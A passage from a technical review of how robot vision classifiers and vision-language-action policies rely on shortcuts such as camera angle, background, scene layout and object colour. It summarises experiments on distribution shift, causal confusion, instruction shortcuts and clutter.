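The network had been trained on few tilted examples. This is a capture bias, but it needn't involve a shortcut, since being upright doesn't distinguish mugs from soap dispensers. The change is therefore closer to a diversity shift than a correlation shift. A similar problem appeared when Pasquale and colleagues trained classifiers on only one of the five kinds of recording. The classifiers worked well only on the kind of movement they were trained on, except that those trained on the free movements also did fairly well on all the others.

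Collecting more frames of the same objects did not help much. In a task with 15 categories, going from 350 to 10,500 training pictures per category made little or no difference for most networks. When the number of pictures stayed at 900 per category but came from seven objects instead of one, accuracy rose by more than 20 points. Many frames of one mug show what that mug looks like from many angles, but they say little about how other mugs vary. (Extra frames did help when the task was to recognise a particular object rather than its category.)

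The clearest hint of a shortcut comes from tests in the same room on a different day, when only the light and small details of the setting had changed. Accuracy fell by about 5% for the most robust classifiers built on unchanged networks, but by almost 30% for some networks in which every layer had been fine-tuned. Adding more frames from the training day lowered accuracy on the other day.

Fine-tuning may have taught the networks something specific to the day, which would explain these results. For example, if the person showed the robot all the mugs in one sitting, the light at that hour would help to identify a mug, but only on that day. The same drop would occur if the networks had adapted to that day's pictures in general, without linking any detail to a category.

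### Lighting and clutter, one at a time

She, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *OpenLORIS-Object*, separately varied the conditions that were mixed together in ARID. Their robots recorded 121 objects from 40 categories in 20 scenes in homes, offices and shopping malls, producing about 1.1 million images, half colour and half depth. They recorded each object at three difficulty levels for each of four factors, varying one factor at a time and keeping the others at the easiest level.

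| Factor | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Strong | Normal | Weak |
| Part of the object hidden | None | 25% | 50% |
| Size in pixels | Over 200 × 200 | In between | Under 30 × 30 |
| Clutter | Simple | Normal | Complex |

The experiment tested lifelong learning, in which a network learns from one batch of images after another, usually without keeping all the old ones. For each factor, She and colleagues trained networks on nine batches in order of difficulty, with three sets of views at each level. They tried nine training methods and tested each network on all nine batches after every stage.

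Lighting was the hardest factor, with lower scores on all four measures than clutter, size or hidden parts. Networks were 40 to 50% accurate on batches they had not yet been trained on, and around 60% accurate over all batches.

The 40 to 50% figure is the experiment's closest measure of a distribution shift, but it doesn't isolate a change in conditions. The nine batches allow 36 pairings of a training stage with a later batch, and in nine of these the two batches have the same difficulty and differ only in viewpoint. The overall accuracy also reflects forgetting, because a network trained on dim pictures can get worse at bright ones. The method that kept and reused all the old images did best.

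ARID and *OpenLORIS-Object* both found that clutter isn't the main obstacle to recognition. They differ on size, which was the biggest problem in ARID but less of a problem than lighting in *OpenLORIS-Object*. The levels of size and lighting have no common scale, so making the weak light a little brighter could have changed the ranking. ARID also tested the network on new objects, while *OpenLORIS-Object* used the same objects in training and testing, and a network may be able to recognise a familiar mug by its colour even when its image is tiny.

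The results also do not explain why lighting was so hard. Weak light removes detail, as distance does, but it also changes colours, which could cause errors in a network that had learned to rely on them.

*IROS 2019 Lifelong Robotic Vision Challenge Lifelong Object Recognition Report* (She, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes a more severe failure in a competition based on this dataset. More than 150 teams took part, using recordings of 69 objects. Six of the eight finalists scored above 92% on the ordinary test, and the best scored 99.56%. On a bonus set with new backgrounds and "some deformation", all eight scored between 1.39% and 21.86%.

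The ordinary test used about a tenth of the frames from the same recordings that supplied the training pictures, so many test pictures probably had a near copy in the training set. A network could therefore do well by memorising the recordings, including their backgrounds.

The bonus set changed the backgrounds and introduced deformation at the same time, so the scores can't show how much each contributed to the drop. The team that scored 99.56% had used an automatic method to remove the background before classifying the object, yet it scored only 19.54% on the bonus set. The highest bonus score came from a team whose method had no such step. The removal may have worked poorly on the new scenes, or the deformation may have caused much of the drop.

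### Making web photographs look more like a robot's

If framing makes robot pictures difficult, giving web photographs a robot's framing before training should help. D'Innocente and colleagues tried this by cropping each ImageNet photo to a box 20% larger than the object's bounding box, then zooming in on a random part of the crop by a factor of up to two. This often left the object off-centre or cut off at the edge.

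They trained networks on the original and altered photos, then used the networks' internal representations to train simple classifiers on three other datasets. Only HelloiCubWorld came from a robot. The others were the turntable set and JHUIT-50, which shows 50 objects and hand tools from a camera rotating around them. D'Innocente and colleagues also made a version of the turntable set in which they moved each crop off-centre by 30%. These are the results for AlexNet, an early image network, using its last convolutional stage:

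| Training photos | HelloiCubWorld, object in robot's hand | JHUIT-50 | Turntable | Turntable, off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 76.7% |
| Cropped to the object | 96.3% | 85.4% | 86.3% | 79.7% |
| Cropped and zoomed | 96.1% | 85.8% | 88.4% | 81.7% |

The largest gain was about seven points, on HelloiCubWorld with a later layer of AlexNet. With the newer Inception-v3, accuracy rose by three to five points on the other two datasets but did not improve on HelloiCubWorld, where it was already very high.

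Framing therefore seems to matter, but the experiment can't measure how much, because cropping also removes background. On HelloiCubWorld, cropping alone did as well as cropping and zooming. The test was also mild, because the final classifiers were trained on the new datasets' own pictures, and Pasquale and colleagues had found that this step alone recovers much of the loss.

ARID is a harder test because Loghmani and colleagues trained their network only on web photos, not on the robot's pictures. They also made the web photos more like a robot's by adding rescaled and partly covered copies, which raised accuracy from 38.8% to 44.1% and closed about a tenth of the 57-point gap. Most of the gain came from the larger pictures, whose accuracy must have risen from about 55% to 64%. Neither set of copies imitated tilted objects or dim rooms, so a better imitation might have closed more of the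 gap.

Most of these experiments measure how far accuracy falls but do not identify the cue the network used. The errors that researchers did examine mostly involved small, distant or tilted objects, which a network can get wrong without relying on a spurious correlation. The background may well have contributed, but how much is unknown.

### What has changed since

Published scores for current vision models on ARID, iCubWorld or *OpenLORIS-Object* are hard to find. Researchers still use *OpenLORIS-Object*, but often to study how networks learn over time. For example, *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) tests its learning methods on features from VGG19, a 2014 network. The old accuracies are therefore a poor guide to what a robot could recognise today.

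ObjectNet shows objects from unusual viewpoints and rotations, and SigLIP2 scored much higher on it than a small network that was equally good on ImageNet. This is indirect evidence that large models trained on web data would cope much better with tilted objects. They may still recognise objects better from some angles than from others. *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) tested CLIP on computer models of objects from 144 directions and found a gap between its average accuracy and its accuracy from the best direction. Distant objects are also likely to remain difficult, because larger models can't restore detail that the camera never captured.

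Newer tests check more than whether a model labels objects correctly. *ZISVFM* (2025) tests whether models can outline each object in scenes that a Fetch robot recorded in places such as drawers and cabinets. *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure* (2026) tests models on 151 tabletop scenes without training them on any, and compares their output with the objects' known identities and positions. A robot needs this information to act, and a model can name a cup correctly without locating it well enough for a gripper to pick it up.

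Other researchers test vision models as part of a complete robot policy. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) compared three pretrained networks on a two-armed robot that used its own camera to put a cube in a drawer, pick up two cubes and grab a stick. The average success rate was 49.7% with DINOv2, 41.0% with its successor DINOv3 and 17.0% with CLIP. CLIP's enormous variety of training images evidently didn't make it the best choice for a robot's camera. However, these scores depend on grasping and control as well as vision, so they don't show how often each network failed to recognise something.

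Current models can also help by simplifying a policy's visual input. In a simulated lifting task in *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026), changing the tabletop colour cut the success rate of a policy that used raw images from 98.7% to 18.4%. A policy whose input first passed through pretrained vision models still succeeded 91.1% of the time. The pretrained models could evidently pick out the object despite the new colour, which the policy trained on raw images had not learned to do.

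Partly hidden objects were among the hardest for the classifiers tested on ARID, but *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found that robot policies often still succeed when an object is heavily covered, and fail when the familiar layout of the scene changes. A policy that can reach an object it barely sees is probably relying on the object's usual position, which works only if the object is still there.

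## Robot policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Researchers noticed policies relying on the wrong cues before VLA models existed, in tasks that involved no instructions at all.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets the whole view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other gets the same view with the dashboard masked. The network with the light can get a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. This rule is useless on the road, because the light comes on only once the car is braking, and the network with the masked dashboard drives better.

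The light is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it predicts braking as well as a cause would. Other traces of past actions can mislead a policy in the same way, because people tend to keep doing what they were just doing. To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained policies on simple control tasks and Atari games, with and without access to the demonstrator's previous action. In Pong, they showed that action as a number in the corner of the screen. Policies that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that couldn't, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's moves in held-out recordings more accurately but scored lower when they played, so anyone choosing between the policies with an in-distribution test would have chosen the worse one.

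In these experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the cue by hand to simplified environments, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out. That paper studies a more common case, in which a policy infers the previous action from several past frames and repeats it.

The problem also affects newer imitation methods. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated robots in mazes where a hidden wind disturbs the compass. The demonstrator knew the robot's true orientation, but the learner had only the compass. Methods that used every available reading almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. The two new methods that left out the compass averaged about 90% of the demonstrator's success rate. However, these methods require knowledge of which variables affect which others, and a camera image doesn't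 come with a list of variables.

In causal confusion, the correlation breaks at a different point than in the two-camera problem. The brake light misleads a policy as soon as the policy chooses its own actions, even on the road where the recordings were made. In the two-camera problem, the robot can work perfectly in the laboratory where it was trained until someone changes which camera is paired with which bag.

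### The wrong task in a familiar scene

Xing and colleagues tested whether policies that take instructions still rely on the scene. They ran three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment in SIMPLER, a simulator with realistic versions of two of that dataset's sub-datasets, Bridge and RT-1. The policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge, but all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, a task found only in RT-1.

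The simulated scene probably looked like the RT-1 recordings, and the policies' training data had no examples of putting a spoon on a towel in such surroundings. But Bridge and RT-1 differ in robot arm, camera, furniture and much else, and the demonstration doesn't show which of these differences the policies relied on. To find out what makes a policy learn a shortcut, Xing and colleagues needed datasets whose differences they could control.

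### Swapping the pairs in simulation

Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the ten tasks they chose, the arm has to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl starts in a different place in each task, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction names that place. The original scenes have two bowls, but the researchers removed one so that the arm had only one possible target.

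They then built two sub-datasets, each with its own set of bowl positions and range of camera angles, and with 200 demonstrations per task. In the test they swapped the pairings, so a bowl in a position from one sub-dataset appeared from a camera angle from the other. A policy that looks for the bowl should still find it, but one that uses the camera angle should reach for where the bowl was in training, even if nothing is there now.

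Xing and colleagues tested three models. Diffusion Policy takes only images as input, with no instruction, and MiniVLA is a VLA model with fewer than a billion parameters. They trained both from scratch. They also fine-tuned π0, a much larger pretrained model.

All three policies relied less on the shortcut, and went from no successes to some, when each sub-dataset covered a wider range of camera angles or when the two ranges were closer together. The shortcut score fell before the success rate rose, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the stage at which a policy no longer made the mistake linked to the camera angle but couldn't yet do the task.

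Using more bowl positions per sub-dataset helped MiniVLA and π0 but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues think a policy without instructions, like Diffusion Policy, has trouble identifying which parts of the image matter. But the instruction included the bowl's location, so MiniVLA and π0 may have learned to go to the named place rather than to find the bowl itself.

These results show the direction of each effect but not how large it would be in practice, because Xing and colleagues chose camera ranges around the point where each model's behaviour changed, and the settings differed between models.

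More variety made performance worse in the case described earlier, where each task had its own camera angle. MiniVLA's success rate on swapped pairs fell to zero. The test positions and viewpoints stayed the same, so a harder test can't explain the drop.

Xing and colleagues use a linear model to explain why the distance between the camera ranges matters. The model has two tasks, y = +1 and y = −1, a relevant cue u = y, and an incidental cue v = d · y, where d measures how far apart the two camera positions are. If training starts from zero weights and minimises the squared error, the first step changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its cue varies with y, which is 1 for u and d for v. The incidental cue therefore gains weight faster than the relevant one when d is greater than 1.

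If training continues until the error is zero, the weights are

- weight on u = 1 / (1 + d²)
- weight on v = d / (1 + d²)

When the pairing is swapped, the output for task +1 is (1 − d²) / (1 + d²). Models with d = ½ and d = 2 both fit the training data perfectly, but after the swap the first outputs 0.6 and still chooses the right task, while the second outputs −0.6 and chooses the wrong one.

The sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment differ more in their images than in their instructions, which mostly describe similar actions such as picking up and placing. Xing and colleagues suggest that this is why policies trained on the dataset favour the image over the instruction. Their comparison of image and instruction differences is loose, because they measured the two with different networks, and a policy may represent images and text differently from both.

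### Recordings that break the pairing

Xing and colleagues used the real-robot test with the tissue bag and the snack bag to try out repairs. They started with the 40 recordings in which each bag had its own camera, then changed the data in two ways. In one version, they added recordings, from both cameras, of the arm putting a third object, a piece of paper, in a basket. In the other, they used ZeroNVS, an image-generation model, to create a view from the opposite camera for every original image.

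| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

They ran ten trials for each swapped combination, so each row appears to include 20 trials. The rise from 4 successes to 15 is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 15 and 11 could be, so the experiment can't establish which repair is better.

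It is surprising that the third object helped, because the new recordings still didn't show either bag from the "wrong" camera. A policy could have fit all of them with the rule "if the left camera is on, take the tissue bag unless the instruction mentions paper", which would fail the swapped test. But π0 evidently learned something more general once the correct action depended on the instruction within each camera's recordings.

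The generated views supplied the missing combinations of bag and camera, so if they really helped less, flaws in the images may be the reason. The experiment also lacks a control for the extra data. Filming the third object from only one camera would have shown whether the improvement came from connecting the two cameras or just from more recordings and a third instruction.

Xing and colleagues tried another repair on the banana and watermelon recordings, in which each fruit had its own camera and background. A program cut the fruit out of each image, filled in the background and pasted the other fruit in its place. It then added the original fruit elsewhere in the image as a distractor.

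This lowered the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot. In SIMPLER, a similar procedure lowered it from 1.0 to 0.68, so the policy there still mostly performed the task that the scene suggested. The edited images both broke the link with the scene and added a second object, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Xing and colleagues judged this repair by the shortcut degree rather than the success rate because it was difficult to cut and paste precisely. Pasting also leaves the recorded movements unchanged, even though a grasp that works on a banana may not work on a watermelon.

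### Why the wrong task is better evidence than failure

In the two-camera experiment, π0 failed in 16 of 20 trials with the original recordings. The success rate alone doesn't explain these failures, since poor grasps, hesitation or an unfamiliar view could all have contributed. The shortcut degree averaged 0.6, which is 12 points over the 20 trials. Because ambiguous attempts score half a point, between 8 and 12 of the failures must have been clear cases of the wrong task.

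With the third object added, π0 still failed five times, but the arm tried to follow the instruction every time. Those failures had another cause, so further work on the camera correlation wouldn't fix them.

The swapped design lets the experimenter predict the wrong task in advance. It also rules out some simpler explanations, since both cameras and both bags are familiar. Swapping the pairs in both directions helps because an arm that always reached for the tissue bag would seem to follow the camera in one direction and the instruction in the other. If it could grasp the bag reliably, it would succeed about half the time, well above the 20% that Xing and colleagues observed.

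*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a coffee-making test in which GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly in every trial when the instruction used "top" or "bottom". This was the model that had linked "red" to a downward movement, and when the instruction named a colour and the colours had changed places, it was right only 5% of the time. Random guessing between two objects would score near 50%, so 5% points to a consistent wrong rule.

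The results for another model, π0.5, are harder to interpret. It was right in 70% of the trials for "red" and 35% for "blue", and it often stopped early. The researchers suspect that the learned downward movement and the sight of the red object at the top cancelled each other out. If so, a shortcut can also make a robot fail without clearly doing any task, and a test that counts only clear cases of the wrong task will underestimate the shortcut's effect.

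Xing and colleagues do not report how well their human scorers agreed, and the half marks depend most on the scorer's judgement. Later studies avoid this problem by having the simulator record which object the gripper touches or where it first closes.

### A bookshelf with a white background

In the two-camera recordings, the correlation was perfect. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, planted a weaker one in a task without instructions, then looked for the demonstrations responsible. A robot arm had to take a book off a shelf. If the book stood alone, the arm could pull it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, the arm had to pull vertically so that the other book wouldn't fall. The 120 demonstrations were divided as follows:

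| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

Both movements were equally common overall, but 75% of the demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull. In tests against a white background, a diffusion policy trained on these data succeeded in 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, and the book then fell.

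To find out which demonstrations had caused the failures, Agia and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how a trained model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. For a recorded step with observation s and action a, and a step in a test trial with observation s′ and action a′, the influence is

influence = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ · C⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a)

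Here ∇ℓ(s, a) is the gradient of the training loss on the recorded step, ∇log π(a′ | s′) is the direction to move the parameters to make the test action more likely, and C describes the curvature of the loss. A positive value means the recorded step made the test action more likely.

The score of a whole demonstration is the average, over the test trials, of

(R / H) · (sum of the influences of all its steps on all steps of the trial)

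where H is the number of steps, and R is +1 if the trial succeeded and −1 if it failed. A demonstration gets a low score if it encouraged the movements in failed trials. Agia and colleagues used 25 test trials to compute the scores, dropped the demonstrations with the lowest ones and trained a new policy. Its success rate was 84%. The method had mainly picked out horizontal pulls against a white background, and removing them weakened the correlation.

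A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to tell images of successful trials from images of failed ones, then discards demonstrations that resemble the failures. On the bookshelf, the failed test trials tended to have a book on top, so the classifier appeared to treat that book as a sign of failure, which was itself a spurious correlation. Discarding demonstrations with a stacked book would strengthen the correlation with the white background and remove the only examples of the correct movement.

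Influence scores identify demonstrations that lead to failure, whatever the reason, so the higher success rate doesn't prove that the background was the cause. In another experiment, Agia and colleagues had a robot tuck a box under a shelf, either by sliding it or by picking it up. They changed the box's weight distribution in a way the camera couldn't see, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the box and always failed. After influence-based selection, success rose to at least 84%, although no visual cue was misleading.

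The evidence that the arm was responding to the background is the particular mistake it made, together with the demonstrations that the method removed. Agia and colleagues tested only white backgrounds. A test with a dark background would have strengthened the evidence, because if a white background triggers a horizontal pull, a dark one should make the arm pull vertically even when the book stands alone.

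Similar links may arise in other real-robot data. *ATHENA* (2026) describes a task called Box Return in which the scene's appearance, the presence of an obstacle and the arm's motion are correlated across the demonstrations.

### Shortcuts in a standard benchmark

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour in models fine-tuned on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. This addresses the strongest objection to the experiments above, which is that the researchers planted the correlations. Fang, Feng and colleagues kept LIBERO's scenes but gave the robot a different task that was possible in each one. They recorded how often it did the new task and how often it did the task it had been trained to do in that scene.

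| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the practised object | Completed the requested task | Completed the practised task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

All three models had completed at least 94% of LIBERO's original tasks. When they failed the new tasks, they often carried out the practised task from start to finish, so the failures weren't due to general clumsiness. Some requested objects were new to the models, which makes the low success rates harder to interpret, but unfamiliar objects alone don't explain why the arm so often completed the old task.

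The models also completed many of the original tasks without any instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials, π0.5 in 51.7% and π0 in 18.5%. But in one group of tasks, where the scene is always the same and only the instruction identifies the task, none of the models succeeded in more than about 10% of trials without an instruction. This suggests that they were inferring the task from the scene in the other groups.

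When Fang and colleagues then removed the practised object from one set of scenes, the average success rate on the requested tasks doubled from 20% to 40%. This fits the idea that the object drew the arm towards the old task, but the arm also has fewer ways to fail in a scene with fewer objects.

Better pretraining data may not stop a policy from ignoring new instructions after fine-tuning. Xing and colleagues cite π0.5 as a model whose developers largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and used more carefully controlled data. It followed the new instructions more often than the other two models, but after fine-tuning on LIBERO it still completed the practised task more than four times as often as the requested one.

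### Following the instruction to the wrong place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual explanation for such failures, that the policy ignores the instruction, is true of only some models. They tested six VLA models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed.

When Zhang and colleagues asked for a different object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to where the original task's object had been. The instruction made almost no difference. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 instead went to where the newly requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. These models used the instruction to recall a location rather than to find the object. The researchers call this an instruction shortcut.

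Zhang and colleagues' findings don't necessarily contradict those of Fang and colleagues, who recorded which object the arm touched, not where it went. Suppose the arm goes to where the requested object used to be and touches the practised object, which is now there. This would count as doing the practised task under Fang's measure, but as an instruction shortcut under Zhang's if the places could be told apart.

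π0.5 behaved the least consistently of the models. When Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object, π0.5 reached it in 42 of 200 trials, while the other models almost always went to the old place. π0.5 usually went to the wrong place even though it had the information it needed. Inside the model, the words naming the object were linked to the correct part of the image. After the researchers moved a wine bottle, for example, the share of attention from its name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%.

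To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the arm's movement. On the indirect route, the instruction goes to the parts of the network that process the image, which then pass information to the part that produces the movement. On the direct route, the instruction goes straight to the part that produces the movement. The researchers also used a stricter count that left out reaches to places where a shortcut could have led the arm by chance.

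| Version of π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 |
| Indirect route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The route through the image helped the arm find the moved object, while the direct route from the instruction pulled it back to the old place. A standard test doesn't reveal this conflict because both routes normally lead to the same place. When the object was in its usual position, π0.5 reached it in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. With that route blocked, the arm still didn't reach most of the moved objects, so the instruction shortcut is only part of the explanation. π0 never reached the moved object with either route blocked.

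This finding shows a limitation of the two-camera experiment. The bags stayed in almost the same positions, so a policy could pass the swapped test by going to the named bag's usual place without visually locating it. Adding the third object clearly stopped π0 from following the camera, but it may not have taught π0 to find the bag. Testing that would require both swapping the cameras and moving the bags.

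## How clutter makes robots fail

Swapping cameras or moving a bowl leaves the number of objects on the table almost unchanged. In a home, a robot also has to cope with distractors, which can make it fail in four ways:

- A distractor resembles the target, and the policy confuses the two.
- The distractor's presence or position went with a particular action in training, so the policy treats it as a cue.
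- The training scenes contained only the target, so the policy learned to grasp whatever is on the table.
- The distractor hides the target from the camera or gets in the arm's way.

Failures caused by misleading cues or bare training scenes come from dataset bias. A hidden target or a blocked arm would cause trouble even if the training data were perfect. When a robot confuses similar objects, dataset bias may be the cause, because the policy may rely on a feature such as colour that was enough to tell objects apart in training. But the image may also contain too little detail to distinguish them.

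### How much added objects cost

Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, tested five VLA models on 6,000 cluttered scenes. They placed 1 to 12 random household objects around the target in six tasks from SIMPLER. They excluded objects that would make the instruction ambiguous, left gaps between the rest, and discarded scenes in which the target was more than half hidden or impossible to grasp.

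| Model | Success, original scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Success without touching a distractor | Touched a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 87.2% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% | 84.0% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 68.4% |
| OpenVLA (some tasks only) | 53.3% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 59.0% |
| Octo (some tasks only) | 17.3% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 86.7% |

Rasouli and colleagues compared scenes using feature congestion, a measure from research on human vision. It measures how much colour, contrast and orientation vary within each part of an image, at several scales. A pile of groceries scores higher than a plain tablecloth. Because one image can't show what lies behind an object, they combined the score for the robot's camera view with the score for a view from above.

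Success generally fell as the combined score rose. Success also fell as the number of distractors grew, but levelled off after five. The score is useful for predicting difficulty, but it doesn't explain the failures. A patterned tabletop also raises the score, and the calculation doesn't depend on which object is the target.

The contact figures give some idea of how much the distractors obstructed the arm. π0 touched no distractor in 16% of scenes, and it succeeded in 58% of those and 45% of the rest. It had succeeded in 71% of the original scenes, so it seems to have lost some performance even without touching a distractor. CogACT succeeded in 80% of its contact-free scenes, slightly more than in the original ones. These comparisons are rough, because contact is more likely in crowded scenes and picking up the wrong object also counts as contact.

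Partial hiding mattered as well. Success dropped steeply until about 20% of the target was hidden, and SpatialVLA's fell to zero at the highest level. (The paper also lists separate success figures for scenes with and without hiding, but these add up to the overall rate, so they appear to be shares of all scenes.)

Rasouli and colleagues then sorted the failures by whether the robot failed to reach the target, failed to grasp it, or failed after grasping it. CogACT was better at reaching the right object, while π0 was better at grasping but worse at finishing the task. When π0 failed to reach the target, the gripper sometimes stayed more than half a metre away, which suggests that it was heading for something else. In some scenes a robot took a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and in others it passed over a can of 7UP without reaching for it.

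In about 67% of the scenes, at least one of the policies CogACT, π0 and SpatialVLA succeeded, though none succeeded in more than 48% on its own. Many of the failures were avoidable, since another policy completed the same task with the same objects in the way.

The researchers repeated the test on a real arm, with π0 fine-tuned on 42 distractor-free demonstrations of each of four skills. Even one distractor sometimes made the arm go for the wrong object. The researchers then added 45 cluttered demonstrations per skill and fine-tuned again. Success over all the test scenes rose from 47% to 65%, and the share of trials with a collision fell from 38% to 27%. Failures to grasp the target fell only from 29% to 23%.

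Clutter in the training data helped less with grasping than with the task as a whole. This fits the idea that some grasps fail for physical reasons, which examples of clutter may not fix. But adding the cluttered demonstrations also doubled the amount of data, and there was no comparison with 45 extra demonstrations on a bare table, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data.

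### Grasping whatever is there

The effect of bare training scenes is easiest to see when the robot should do nothing. For *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), Vo, Hanyu and colleagues recorded 2,000 demonstrations of an arm putting groceries in a bin. Each demonstration showed a single object, which the instruction always named. They fine-tuned several VLA models on these recordings, then put one object on the table and asked for a different one, such as mustard when only ketchup was there.

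π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 often picked up the wrong object in more than 75% of trials. In a larger test, π0.5 correctly left the object alone in at most about 40% of trials, and the other models did so in only 10 to 15%.

Vo and colleagues attribute this to an "object-presence prior", a learned tendency to grasp whenever a suitable object is visible. With one object on the table, the image alone determined the task, so the models did not need the instruction, as with the two-camera recordings.

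The absent-target test has a weakness, however, because no demonstration showed the arm staying still. Even a policy that used the object's name correctly would have had no example to follow. A test with distractors is fairer because the policy has practised the right action. All the models succeeded in at least 80% of trials when the named object was alone, but the ordinary models' success rates fell below 10% as Vo and colleagues added up to seven distractors. Picking one of eight objects at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so the object's name seems to have had almost no influence.

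They also tested a version in which a separate vision-language model found the named object and the bin, and a program removed everything else from the images before they reached the policy. The policy was still trained only on single-object scenes. With depth information, this version succeeded in about 80% of trials with seven distractors, and it refused about 95% of requests for absent objects.

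Masking hid the distractors from the policy but left them on the table, where the arm could still hit them. The same kind of policy could do the task once the images again resembled the training scenes, so obstruction can't explain most of the original drop in performance.

Some policies grasp even when there is nothing to grasp. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a test of π0.5 after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations with fruit and a basket. When asked for a lemon that wasn't there, the robot took a distractor if one was on the table and closed its gripper on air if the table was empty. An object-presence prior can't explain the grasp at an empty table. The policy had probably memorised where to grasp, as the policies that followed an instruction shortcut had.

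### When a distractor looks like the target

In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) distinguished confusion about objects from a loss of skill. They trained Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a policy that learns one task from camera images without an instruction, on 100 simulated demonstrations of moving an object to a container. The object and container were in random positions, with no distractors. The policy succeeded in 99.7% of trials in similar scenes. The researchers then added objects or containers that matched the originals in colour, in shape or in neither.

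They measured each step only in trials where the earlier steps had succeeded:

| Added to the scene | Picked the right object | Lifted it, once picked | Placed it correctly, once lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects of the target's colour | 39.2% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Two containers of the right shape | 97.5% | not given | 33.9% |

When distractors shared the target's colour, the policy usually chose the wrong object. When it chose the right one, it nearly always completed the task, so the distractors had impaired its choice of object rather than its skill at the task. Containers of the right shape did not affect picking in this way and mostly caused errors in placing.

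The policy evidently relied on colour to find the object and on shape to find the container. Each cue was enough in training because the scene contained no similar objects. Chavan and colleagues caution that this pattern may depend on the objects they used, since they didn't test every combination of colour and shape.

To test whether the policy could learn to avoid the confusion, the researchers pasted artificial distractors into the training images. In tests with a mixture of distractors, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 64.0%. In an easier task, where the container never moved, it rose from 39.5% to 100%. At least in the easier task, the images therefore contained enough detail to identify the target, and the confusion came from training on bare scenes.

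A policy that has learned to ignore distractors can still fail because it can't locate what it needs. In the harder task, most of the remaining errors were in finding the container. Pasting distractors into the images had made the policy's internal representation almost insensitive to them, but the representation still encoded the container's position poorly. A version that was also given pictures of the target, and whose attention was supervised, encoded the position better and succeeded in 88.5% of trials. On a real arm, this version succeeded in 25 of 40 trials with distractors, while the ordinary policy failed all 40.

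Some look-alike errors occur instead because the image has lost detail, which more varied training scenes can't restore. VLA models often receive small images so that they can react quickly. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, limiting a vision-language model to a single image of 224 by 224 pixels cut its score on a test of locating objects from 29.5 to 7.5.

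The same study replaced a red apple with a red block in the same place. Policies frequently grasped the block, although π0.5 correctly left it alone in 85% of trials. On a cluttered desk with a new layout, all the policies, including π0.5, often took things they should have left, such as a computer mouse instead of rubbish. The input images were equally small in both tests, so image size alone doesn't explain why π0.5 did well with the block but often failed on the desk. Crowding or the unfamiliar layout must have contributed.

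Confusion and obstruction can also occur in the same task. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) describes a real robot that had to clear a space around a grape before picking it up. π0.5 twice mistook an eggplant for the grape, perhaps because of its colour. The robot also failed when the grape and its neighbours were about the same height, because it kept pushing without separating them, a problem that better recognition would not have solved.

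### When a distractor becomes a cue

A policy can be sensitive to distractors even when it doesn't have to recognise them. For *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a policy that receives a list of object positions instead of images. A separate vision system tracks the objects, so the position of a distractor, such as a banana, always appears in the same place in the list. The policy therefore can't confuse the banana with the target unless the tracker makes a mistake.

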